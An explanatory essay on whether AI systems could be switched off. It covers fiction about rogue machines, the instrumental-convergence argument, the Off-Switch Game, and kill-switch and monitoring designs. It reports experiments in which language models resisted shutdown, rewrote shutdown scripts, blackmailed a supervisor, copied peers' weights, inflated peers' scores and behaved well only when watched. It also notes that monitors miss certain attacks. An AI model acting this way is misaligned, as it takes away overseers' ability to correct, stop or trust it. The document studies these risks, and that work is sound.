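This time the attackers are teenagers under the control of an image on their phones. Bui describes what follows in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die's Cliffhanger Ending Was Intentional*, an article for the website Inverse. The man and two of his recruits reach the boy who will invent the AI and find that it is already awake and controlling him. One of the recruits, Ingrid, who is allergic to Wi-Fi, plugs in the code. Friends they had lost on the way immediately turn up alive, and the teenagers are happy and free. The man senses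 that this is too perfect, apologises to Ingrid and travels back again. She then works out that she is inside a simulation.

The AI beats them by showing them an ending in which they win. Its mistake is to make the ending too neat. With a more believable one, the man would have stayed and never tried again. He can return any number of times, but only if he knows he has lost. In most films about AI he would know, because defeat involves explosions. Back in the diner, he has a new plan to give everyone in the world Ingrid's allergy. The film ends with neither side beaten, and Verbinski told Bui that "there's still more work to be done".

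### When the switch fails or comes too late

Fredric Brown's *Answer* (1954) is about a page long. An engineer named Dwar Ev throws a switch that links the computers of ninety-six billion planets into a single machine. His colleague asks it whether there is a God, a question no single computer has been able to answer. "Yes, now there is a God," it replies. Dwar Ev leaps for the switch, but a bolt of lightning strikes him down and fuses the switch shut.

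Dwar Ev has nearly everything a hero needs. He knows exactly where the weak point is, he is standing beside it, and he acts at once. But by the time he learns that the machine is dangerous, it can already stop him. The earlier computers could not have warned him, because the danger appears only when somebody connects them. The lightning is fantasy, and Brown gives no reason to think a real computer could do anything like it, but his story is an excellent description of a failure that people discover only when it is too late to correct.

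The ending was popular enough to become a cliché. In 1986, when Raymond Leonard published *Omega*, a novel about a supercomputer built to solve all of humanity's problems, the reviewer Dave Langford complained that it took endless pages to reach Brown's "timeworn punchline".

Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947) leaves people alive and in comfort. Robots called humanoids arrive in a small town under orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over all the work, and then anything that might hurt somebody, including driving, carpentry and most sport. They operate on the brain of anyone who is unhappy about this. Their inventor, Sledge, is hiding from them in the town. He tries to destroy the distant installation that controls them, but they have already shielded it. Then they operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and no longer believes that he invented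 them. His landlord, Underhill, understands what has happened and learns to pretend to be happy.

Williamson's humanoids don't hate anyone or want power, and they follow their instructions faithfully. The story is therefore an exception to the claim in VICE that the AI in fiction always decides for itself that it must wipe out humanity. The humanoids' goal sounds right but turns out to be badly wrong. They remove both the means to resist and the desire to, which they treat as an illness. Billions of people survive, but a second attempt needs someone who is free to act and still wants to. Williamson continued the fight in a novel, *The Humanoids* (1949), where the rebels also lose.

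In Joseph Sargent's film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the hero makes several attempts to stop a rogue computer, and all of them fail. Charles Forbin has built Colossus, a computer that controls the American nuclear arsenal from inside a mountain. He has sealed it in with its own power supply so that no enemy can tamper with it, which also protects it from him. Colossus soon detects a Soviet counterpart, Guardian, and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles and continue to threaten them until the governments restore it. One missile gets through and destroys a Soviet oil complex and a nearby town.

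Forbin's side then tries to overload Colossus with data, and the computer has the programmers responsible shot. The military tries to disable the warheads in secret during routine maintenance, but Colossus notices and detonates two of them in their silos, killing thousands. Forbin also tells Colossus that a colleague is his mistress so that it will let them spend nights unobserved and plan in private, but their plans fail. At the end Colossus announces its rule over the world and tells Forbin that people will come to love it.

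Colossus does not need to hide its intentions for long, because its makers give it the missiles on the day they switch it on. After that, each failed attempt to stop it gets people killed, and Colossus learns what they are likely to try next. The film has no sequel, but D. F. Jones, who wrote the original novel, continued the story. In *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), people disable the computer with the help of Martians. In the next book, the Martians arrive and demand half of the Earth's oxygen, which would kill nearly a quarter of humanity.

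In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina* (2014), the stakes are much smaller. Nathan, who owns a search-engine company, has built a humanlike robot named Ava in a remote house. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to judge whether it is conscious. The actual test is whether Ava can persuade Caleb to help it escape. Nathan therefore expects deception, and as a simple safeguard the doors lock when the power fails. Ava has been causing the power cuts so that it can talk to Caleb unobserved. Caleb secretly reprograms the system so that the next cut will open the doors, and Nathan finds out only afterwards.

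In *Ex Machina*, Ava and another robot stab Nathan. Ava then walks past Caleb, who is locked in, and leaves on the helicopter that was coming for him. Nathan had built a series of robots before Ava, at least one of which smashed its own arms trying to get out, and he meant to replace Ava with a better model. Those earlier failures did not prepare him for a robot that could recruit his guest. Nobody outside the house knows what has happened, so nobody has a reason to look for Ava. People in general have lost nothing yet, and they could still stop one robot if somebody were able to warn them.

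Guerrilla Games' *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017) begins centuries after people have lost. In the 2060s, a company's war robots, which build copies of themselves and consume living things as fuel, stop accepting orders. The robots have a shutdown code, but nobody can break the encryption before the machines strip the planet of life. The scientist Elisabet Sobeck designs an AI named GAIA to work after everyone is dead. One of GAIA's subsystems spends decades cracking the code and switches the robots off. GAIA then restores plants and animals and grows new people from stored embryos.

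The kill switch works, but only after everyone it should have protected is dead. What follows resembles a retry, but different people make the second attempt. They don't inherit the earlier generation's knowledge, because Ted Faro, who owns the company that built the robots, deletes the archive that Sobeck's team has prepared for them. Sobeck has also planned for GAIA to fail. If the restored world proves uninhabitable, a subsystem called HADES will wipe it clean so that GAIA can start again. HADES goes rogue and tries to do this to a world full of people, but the game's heroine, Aloy, stops it. The game therefore ends in an ordinary victory, although the earlier generation lost completely.

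### Do people always get a second chance?

Brown's and Williamson's stories, both more than seventy years old, show that fiction doesn't always offer a second chance. They aren't isolated cases, since people lose in about a fifth of the threatened catastrophes in Boyd's informal tally.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that writers often let people lose but seldom let humanity end. Brown's story stops before anyone learns what the new god wants. Williamson and Sargent leave humanity alive under permanent supervision. Only a handful of people are harmed in Garland's film, and in *Horizon Zero Dawn* everyone dies but an AI creates new humans. Humanity also survives in Brian Aldiss's short story *Neanderthal Planet*, where intelligent machines keep the last 19,940 humans on a reserve and mostly ignore them. These are only a few stories, however, and there are surely others in which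 nobody is left.

The obvious cause of the bias is that a story needs characters. A writer who kills everyone has to stop there, as Brown nearly does, or find new people. Commerce probably strengthens the bias in films, since a studio that hopes for a sequel has good reason to keep some characters alive. *Colossus* earned about $309,000 on a budget of $2 million, while *Terminator 3* earned $433 million with an ending in which billions die but the leads survive in a bunker. However, one flop from 1970 doesn't show that audiences reject defeat, and *Colossus* had no stars of Schwarzenegger's rank.

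*AI 2027*, published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, comes closer to what the one-try argument describes. It presents a forecast as a story with two endings. In both, staff at an invented company find evidence that their most capable AI system is working against them, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending, the committee carries on. Later systems win the government's trust, and in 2030 they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee slows down, shuts the system off and has its staff build successors that are easier to monitor. Nobody fights a machine in either version. People have one good opportunity to start again, while they still control the computers that the suspect system runs on.

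## Would a capable system let itself be switched off?

In most victory endings, the machine fails to foresee or prevent the move that defeats it. HAL foresees the move but still loses, because it doesn't control an airlock. Whether a real system would stop people from switching it off is an old question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Alan Turing imagined keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". Some people have since argued that a machine has no reason to resist being switched off unless somebody programs it to protect itself. Others think that almost any goal would give it a reason to.

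Researchers can now test language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots, by telling them that a shutdown is coming. The Common Dreams opinion piece *AI Shutdown Resistance* (2026) suggests that real AI may be harder to shut down than HAL. The experiments give that claim some support, but much less than you might think from their most quoted figures.

### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

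The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave the argument its best-known form. Omohundro (2008) argues that, without special precautions, even a harmless-sounding chess-playing robot will resist people who try to turn it off. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reasons that a robot that is off plays no chess, so a robot with the goal of playing good chess should try to stay on. Stuart Russell, a co-author of *The Off-Switch Game*, makes the same point about a robot sent to fetch coffee, saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

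Neither robot is afraid of anything. Staying on is simply a means to the chess or the coffee. Researchers call this an instrumental goal, and they call it convergent because so many different final goals lead to it. The argument has four premises:

1. The system has a goal and chooses its actions by how much they advance it.
2. It will achieve more of its goal if it keeps running.
3. It can tell that people may switch it off, and it can do something about it.
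4. Nothing else it aims at outweighs the benefit of staying on.

If all four hold, the system will act to stay on.

The second premise depends on the goal. A robot that has to win as many games as possible can always use more time, but a robot that has to fetch one cup of coffee gains nothing by staying on after it delivers the cup. The third depends on the system's abilities. A chess program has no information about its power supply, however well it plays. An agent that can read files and run commands may come across the program that is about to stop it.

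Critics have attacked the first premise most often. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from a research project at Utrecht University, disputes Omohundro's view of existing AI systems as goal-seekers that will treat anything in their way as an obstacle. The objection is partly right about language models. Their training rewards them for producing suitable text, and whatever goal they pursue comes largely from the user and may be gone by the next conversation. The objection was stronger in 2018, before developers sold agents that work on a task for hours. The argument also works with a temporary goal, because the system only has to pursue it until somebody tries to interrupt.

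The philosopher David Thorstad concentrates on the fourth premise in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026). He points out that a system may have many goals, including respect for what people want, so staying on could serve one goal and damage the others. Omohundro allows for this in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), published on his own website, Self-Aware Systems, where he defines a drive as a tendency that a system will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. Thorstad adds that occasional resistance is not enough to support the case for an AI catastrophe. The system would have to resist when people are asking it to stop because it is about to cause a disaster, and a disaster would set back many goals, including most of those a developer would try to instil.

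Thorstad is right that the conclusion doesn't follow without the fourth premise. But the one-try argument is about misaligned systems, which could have too little respect for human wishes, or none. So the disagreement is mostly about how reliably training produces that respect.

Two mathematical results are meant to answer this question in advance, and Thorstad criticises both. The first is a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent that can press its own shutdown button, leave it alone or prevent anyone from pressing it. If the agent's preferences and reasoning meet six conditions, it will prevent the button from being pressed whenever it prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the button. Thorstad offers his dog as a counterexample. It would rather eat something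 foul that it finds on a walk, but it drops the thing when he tells it to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to carry on and still stop on request. The agent also learns from the request that somebody thinks something is going wrong.

The second result, by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, concerns a situation that the system never met in training. Several different sets of rewards may fit everything it learned, and the researchers assume that it is equally likely to have acquired any of them. If switching off is best under one set, then swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a state the system could return to for ever gives another set, under which a patient system does better by carrying on. If there are nine such states, each set that favours shutdown has nine equally likely counterparts that don't, so the chance that the system accepts shutdown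 is at most one in ten.

The result's weak point is its assumption of equal likelihood. Thorstad compares this to supposing that somebody who has learned not to steal garden snakes is as likely as not to steal an albino one. Today's models do apply what they learn to new cases, though not perfectly, so the result doesn't give a realistic probability. He accepts the more modest worry that models may get too little practice with shutdown requests during training.

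### The Off-Switch Game

Suppose that a system does care about what people want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether it would then leave its off switch alone. Their game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action and isn't sure how much good or harm it would do her. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass her, for instance by disabling the switch.
- It can switch itself off, which has a value of 0.
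- It can tell her what it proposes and wait while she decides whether to let it go ahead or switch it off.

The robot's only aim is to do what is best for the human, and she can judge the action better than it can. Here, "the robot prefers an option" means only that the option has the highest expected value.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person who controls its off switch with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, which is worse than switching off, worth 0. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from her decision whether the action is good.

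A more confident robot has less to learn from her. If the action is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1, acting is worth 7 and waiting 9, so the advantage of waiting falls from 6 to 2. If the robot were certain, the advantage would be zero.

Now suppose she makes the wrong choice a quarter of the time. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 6.25. That is less than 7, so the robot, which is trying to benefit her, bypasses her.

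| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Wait, human always right | Wait, human wrong a quarter of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 6.25 |

The doubtful robot in the first row still waits for the human, and would keep waiting until she was wrong about 43 per cent of the time. The confident robot stops waiting once her error rate passes 18 per cent. Uncertainty therefore makes a robot more tolerant of human mistakes.

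The researchers' own model of human error is slightly more favourable to the human, because it assumes people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The parameter β measures how erratic the human is, and she allows an action of value U with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). With β set to 10, she wrongly blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time and wrongly allows the bad one 12 per cent of the time. Waiting is then worth about 6.3 to the confident robot, so it still bypasses her.

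Sometimes a system should not let itself be switched off. The researchers' example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident robot could reach the same conclusion about competent adults. VIKI in *I, Robot* is a fair illustration, since it is sure it knows what is good for people and thinks they are bad judges of it.

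Designers can't solve the problem by making a robot as uncertain as possible. In the researchers' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what it actually knew, and extra deference reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows the same trade-off more formally. An overconfident robot that knows people are irrational has less reason to let them switch it off, while one that is too uncertain defers so often that it is of little use.

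### What the game assumes

The most important assumption is that the robot has no aims except the human's. Suppose instead that it values carrying out a plan of its own at 10, whatever the plan does to her, and expects her to switch it off 40 per cent of the time. Waiting for her decision is then worth 6 on average, while bypassing her is worth 10. The robot no longer learns anything about what it values from her decision, so the switch is only a hazard to it. It is in the same position as Omohundro's chess robot, and uncertainty about human wishes does nothing to restrain it.

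The researchers also left out any penalty or risk for disabling the switch, and suggested adding one as an extension. Suppose that the selfish robot's attempt succeeds with probability q, and that failure leads to certain shutdown. The attempt is worth 10q, so the robot waits as long as q is below 0.6. While it waits, it behaves the same way as a robot that respects people. Good conduct from a system that would probably lose a contest for its off switch is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it could win. Much of the force of the one-try argument comes from this.

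The other assumptions matter less to that argument but would matter to an engineer. The game has only one round. The human understands the proposed action well enough to judge it, which may not be true if the plan is complicated. Her decision is the robot's only source of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with another source might disable the switch, get the information there, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a message from the human to the robot and shows that she has no reason to lie in it, but it still assumes that the robot's sole objective is to satisfy human preferences.

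A different approach is to make an agent indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes experiments by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a small grid, where pressing a button gives extra moves. An ordinary agent learns to press the button if the extra moves lead to more coins. Cullen's agents choose between the short game and the long one more or less at random, and then collect as many coins as they can in the time they have. Since they don't favour the longer game, they have no reason to fight for it. Thorstad objects that they take the short game about half the time, however many coins they give up. This kind of safety would make a product less useful, and he thinks researchers should establish how serious shutdown resistance is before developers accept that loss.

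### What language models do when researchers warn them

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, ran the best-known experiment. In Thorstad's account, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, the model received a warning that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the three most capable models in the test, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

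At that stage the researchers had not told the models to accept the shutdown. When they added an instruction to allow it, the rate of resistance fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When told to allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the researchers said that the instruction took priority over every other. *Existential Indifference* (2026), which proposes training AI to have no preference for its own continuation, cites a maximum of 97 per cent from the same research, despite explicit instructions not to interfere. Palisade varied both the wording and the placement of its instructions, which presumably explains the difference.

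Google DeepMind's interpretability team repeated the test with small changes. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports 1,000 runs of each version with the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the team only warned the model of the shutdown, it accepted at once in 7 per cent of runs. When the team told it beforehand to comply, the figure rose to 84 per cent. When the team also told it that the shutdown took priority over the maths and explained how to comply, it complied every time, even when told that it would be deleted and replaced by a newer model. The same instructions worked every time on o3 and the smaller o4-mini, in 500 runs each.

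In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published the newest replications, which tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model disabled the shutdown software in 39 per cent of runs when given only a warning and in 2 per cent when the researchers told it to allow shutdown. Rzeczpospolita's *Sztuczna inteligencja sabotowała mechanizm wyłączania. Niepokojące wyniki badań*, a Polish newspaper report on the same tests, gives the second figure as 2.56 per cent. Fangcun received no money from DeepSeek and used the service that any customer can buy.

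A second Beijing organisation, Concordia AI, tested a larger DeepSeek model a month later, this time at the company's request. According to its *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the two sides agreed the fee beforehand and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) gives a resistance rate of 40 per cent in tests without added safeguards. The two groups' figures are close, but both are for models from one developer, so they are weak evidence of how common the behaviour is elsewhere.

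The table gives the share of runs in which each model resisted. The columns show what the researchers told it.

| Source and model | Warning only | Told to allow shutdown | Told that shutdown takes priority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Palisade, in Thorstad: GPT-5 | 88–95% | 0% | – |
| Palisade, in Thorstad: o3 | 88–95% | 2% | – |
| Palisade, in Thorstad: Grok 4 | 88–95% | 72% | 2% |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 16% | 0% |
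| Fangcun, in Rzeczpospolita: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017 | 39% | 2.56% | – |

The rates for Gemini are not comparable with the others. Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including harmless responses such as trying to hand in the answers early, whereas Palisade counted only successful resistance. Comparisons within each row are more reliable, and in every row clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance.

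### A drive to survive, or confusion about the task?

Google DeepMind's team interprets this pattern as confusion. The model had one instruction to finish the problems and another to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing, and it had to guess which took priority. When it failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it had to complete the task or at least save its progress. When the team moved the shutdown to after the answers were handed in, all three models complied in every run. On this reading, the danger is an accident caused by unclear instructions. The team doesn't rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, but it thinks the experiment is too noisy to detect one.

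In the discussion below the team's post, one critic argued that the behaviour can be explained, and is worrying, without a survival drive. A model that blocks a shutdown so that it can finish its maths has found a harmful means to an innocent end, as the chess robot does. Clear instructions can suppress the blocking, but developers can't list every harmful means beforehand, and the critic expects training on longer tasks to make such reasoning stronger. Another participant distinguished a narrow explanation, in which the model resists because the shutdown would interrupt its current task, from a general one, in which training has left it inclined to preserve itself whenever it can. This participant argued that the narrow explanation accounts for all the results.

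The critic is right that "it only wanted to finish the task" is a form of Omohundro's argument, so it can't refute that argument. But the evidence so far favours the narrow version. The two versions differ most when no task is left to protect, and then the three models Google DeepMind tested didn't resist at all. A system that resists only to finish its task is less alarming than one that always resists shutdown, because a clear order can stop it. It would still be a problem in an emergency, when an operator may not have time to find the right wording.

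Thorstad adds that Palisade's models faced no choice that would hurt anyone, and that one task is too little to support broad conclusions. He also notes that Grok 4 accounts for most of the resistance that continued despite an instruction to allow shutdown, and that most of the results for the other twelve models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. These are good reasons not to expect the 90 per cent figures to hold for future systems, but they don't show that those systems will be safe, particularly as more capable models may find more ways to finish an interrupted task.

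A model that complies in all 1,000 runs of a test could still resist in about 0.3 per cent of cases, because a model with that rate would get through 1,000 runs without a failure about one time in twenty. That rate would matter to a company running millions of instances. The models may also have recognised that they were being tested. In its reasoning, Gemini raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in a third of the runs where it failed to comply after only a warning, and in 89 per cent of its failures when the team had told it to comply. Fangcun reported that DeepSeek's model often seemed to know it was being evaluated. Recognising a test could make a model resist, because it treats getting past the shutdown as the exercise, or make it behave better than it would elsewhere.

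The psychologist Peter J. Marshall questions whether "survival" is the right word. In an essay summarised by Digi24's *De ce refuză unele modele de inteligență artificială să fie oprite?*, he compares the models with a robot vacuum cleaner, which returns to its charger without alarming anyone, and with a rabbit running from a fox. The rabbit's body must constantly rebuild itself to stay alive, while an AI system that interferes with a shutdown program has no comparable stake in continuing. This is a sensible warning against reading feelings into the results, but it doesn't make the behaviour any safer, since Omohundro's robot would resist shutdown without such a stake. Marshall leaves open why some resistance persists under clear instructions.

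Researchers can also look for self-preservation without interrupting a task, which rules out confusion about unfinished work as an explanation. *Existential Indifference* describes a benchmark in which a model decides whether a company should replace one AI system with another. Sometimes the model plays the system already in use and sometimes its possible replacement. If it exaggerates the cost of switching in the first role and dismisses the same cost in the second, that suggests a bias towards keeping itself running.

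### Models that protect other models

The best evidence against the confusion theory comes from experiments in which the model's own shutdown isn't the issue. In earlier tests, some models resorted to blackmail. Thorstad describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and was about to shut it down, and threatened to expose him. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that a Google DeepMind study in March 2026 traced such behaviour largely to prompts that stressed how important the model's goal was. Without that language, the behaviour almost disappeared, and businesses almost never use such language in their prompts.

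A few weeks later, researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz published *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a study whose prompts contained no such language. They placed each model in an invented AI company and asked it to assess another model's work or manage the files that held its weights. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown. Nobody asked the first model to protect the second, and its only information about their past dealings came from documents in the scenario. The paper reports that all eight models protected the other at least sometimes. They inflated its marks, disabled its shutdown or copied its weights elsewhere, and some behaved well only when they expected people to be watching.

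The rates varied widely by model and situation. In 99.7 per cent of trials, Google's Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights in up to 97 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly refused the job openly, called the shutdown unethical and asked for an appeals process. Models also treated their own shutdown differently when another model was present. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31 per cent of trials with a peer present and in 1 per cent without one.

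These results are harder to explain as confusion over which instruction came first, since all the model's instructions asked for an honest assessment. Omohundro's argument doesn't readily explain them either, because saving a colleague gives the model no obvious advantage in its assigned task. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team doesn't know why it happens. The paper lists possible explanations, including role-play, imitation of patterns in the training data, an over-broad idea of harm from safety training and a genuine preference. Role-play deserves particular attention because the invented company is called OpenBrain, like the one in *AI 2027*, and a model trained on that story could have treated the scenario as part of it. The researchers got similar behaviour from Gemini 3.1 Pro when they ran the weight-copying scenarios in software that companies use to build real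 agents, so the laboratory set-up doesn't fully explain the results.

The Bulgarian news article *ИИ иска право на самозащита* ("AI wants a right to self-defence") describes a comparable study from Stuttgart and Oxford. Agents assigned to shut down another system tried to prevent the shutdown in 38.3 per cent of cases, and one called it attempted murder. They tried to prevent it more often when more agents took part and when the shutdown looked more final.

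Whatever the cause, these results bear on the assumption that a friendly machine, such as Vision, will stay on the human side. A company that uses one AI system to watch another needs evidence that the watcher will report what it sees and carry out a shutdown, and in these experiments even a model with nothing at stake often did neither. Companies could give the job to people, or to simple software that can't choose whether to obey. That would take the decision away from the AI, but it wouldn't help with a copy of the weights that another model had already moved to a machine the switch can't reach.

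## Could people reach every copy in time?

People can only stop a machine they can reach. In a victory ending, the heroes find the machine's weak point and reach it in time, and the world can manage without the machine afterwards. Whether real people could do the same depends mostly on who controls the computers. A developer can quickly stop a model that runs only on its own servers. A model that hospitals, banks and airlines rely on may be just as easy to switch off, but the shutdown itself causes damage. If copies are running on computers the developer doesn't control, somebody has to find them first.

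Officials at the British Foreign Office once asked a guest whether people could simply unplug an AI that became too dangerous. The guest's answer became *Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. It describes six properties that make a system "un-unpluggable":

- **Rapidity:** The system gains power or does its damage faster than people can react.
- **Imperceptibility:** People don't notice how powerful it has become, or they know that and don't notice that its aims are harmful.
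- **Robustness:** No single failure stops it. Software engineers work hard to achieve this, because customers expect a service to survive the loss of a few machines.
- **Dependence:** Other things that people value rely on it.
- **Defence:** It can deter or defeat attempts to stop it, for instance with weapons, hacking or propaganda.
- **Expansionism:** It copies itself or grows, as computer viruses and invasive species do.

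One of these properties may be enough if it is strong. Developers want fast, reliable products with many customers, so they have commercial reasons to build in rapidity, robustness and dependence. According to the essay, the other three will probably come mostly from later systems that understand their own situation. Machines in films usually have strong defences and very little robustness.

### A model on its developer's servers

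Cutting off an AI locally is the easiest case, and it is about as easy as films suggest. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* (*Scientific American*, September 2026) quotes Michael Vermeer, a senior physical scientist at the American research institute RAND, who calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", since somebody can cut the servers' power or disconnect them from the network. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far.

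The engineers Gomstyn and Jonker interviewed for IBM, which sells software for governing AI, think ordinary precautions would stop the AI early in most AI films. Ben Gelman, a data scientist at the security firm Sophos, recommends geofencing, which uses hardware to keep a robot inside a set area. Shobhit Varshney of IBM points out that a carmaker can stop its cars remotely and could do the same with a robot. Developers can also limit an AI to a list of approved functions or run it on computers with no outside connections.

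They are right about a single killer robot like M3GAN. The larger machines are harder to control, because their makers often had a reason to leave the precaution out. Gelman says isolation would have kept Skynet away from the nuclear arsenal, but the military built Skynet to take over strategic decisions, and an isolated system couldn't have done that. A remote switch for the robots in *I, Robot* would probably have run through VIKI's own network. In *Ex Machina*, Caleb could have reprogrammed a geofence, just as he reprogrammed the doors. Forbin did isolate Colossus, but the isolation also kept him from getting back in.

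In November 2026, OpenAI described a real system of this kind, *Control Room*, which covers the computers on which the company trains and tests its models. Its public products have separate shutdown systems. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that every research job receives its own identification number. If the job uses a model as an agent, it also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that it is safe to run. Whenever the job needs output from a model, the software running the model checks with Control Room that the job still has permission. After a stop order, the software refuses, so the model produces nothing more for that job.

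The order can take up to 35 seconds to work because the software briefly stores recent permissions to handle the number of requests. The job's own program may keep running, but it can no longer call a model. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses every request, the opposite of the fail-deadly arrangement in *WarGames*. Because OpenAI has made shutdown the default, an attacker who disabled the switch would also stop the models.

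CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring program decides to stop the job. It also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results and no figures on how often it has used the system. Under rules OpenAI described in August, staff who receive an alert must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work it watches.

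Thirty minutes could be too long if the danger is that a model copies itself elsewhere. An 800-gigabyte file of weights would take about 11 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits a second and nearly 18 hours at 100 megabits a second. Limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights would probably help more against this danger than cutting the 35 seconds to zero.

All of this assumes that somebody notices the AI misbehaving. Gelman thinks a second program could easily have caught VIKI's decision to sacrifice people, but real monitors have a mixed record. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, Anthropic ran its monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and missed twenty every time. A system that could work out which twenty it always missed could use only those. The evaluation group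 METR then spent three weeks attacking the monitor and found further weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That is encouraging, but the company already understood the incident when it made the improvements. The monitor is also an AI model, and models have covered for each other in experiments. FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) reports that Microsoft head Satya Nadella supports switches under human control, while Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates calls them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring. Developers need both, since monitoring alone can detect a problem but not stop it.

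A company must also be willing to use its switch. Vermeer told Hall that companies have incentives not to, even when the switch is trivial to build, because a shutdown costs money and gives competitors an advantage. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book about the danger of superhuman AI. They write that when tests showed models planning to steal their own weights, companies kept the models online and found reasons to dismiss each incident.

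That point was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The Insider's Russian news report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes two pauses in OpenAI's training within three months. The second began in September, after a monitor caught a model using a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet.

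The pauses may have been less disruptive than they appear. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that computing assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the week after OpenAI moved its unreleased Astra model to more secure computers in August, but other models took up about 85 per cent of the freed capacity. A company loses fairly little by stopping one research model when its chips can be used for other work, but it would lose much more by withdrawing a product that millions of people use.

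### A model that people depend on

In 2016, Conscious Entities, a blog about the philosophy of mind, discussed a computer that runs air traffic control. Anyone could unplug it, but the planes would still need to land. The blog suggested keeping a simpler back-up system and making sure that people can operate the most important tools by hand. Most stories in which people defeat the AI, including *2001*, ignore the problem of replacing the AI once it is shut down.

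Dependence on AI makes a shutdown more disruptive, and it also leads people to oppose one because they would lose their income or something they enjoy. *Can't we just unplug it?* therefore asks who the "we" in its title would be, and how they would agree to act. It expects early resistance to come as much from emotional attachment as from economic need, and warns against letting people see AI systems as friends or partners. People who love a chatbot might campaign to keep it running even if it had no wish to survive.

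Suppose that a shutdown costs C, ignoring a real danger costs L, and the probability that the alarm is real is p. An operator who weighs only these costs should stop the system when p × L is greater than C. If L is $1 billion and C is $50 million, the operator should stop it once p exceeds 5 per cent. If customers come to depend on the system so heavily that C rises to $500 million, the threshold rises to 50 per cent, and a hostile system could do a lot of harm before p gets that high. If the danger is to humanity as a whole, L is so large that even a slight suspicion justifies stopping, but an early alarm may not show whether the danger is of that kind.

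A company can reduce C in advance. In *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, McEachran (2026) advises businesses to plan for a sudden shutdown, which could disrupt their daily work. Eran Kahana, a research fellow at Stanford Law School, told Hall that a kill switch is a collection of measures for stopping, isolating and safely winding down a system. He thinks these measures can't work unless the company has settled its policies first.

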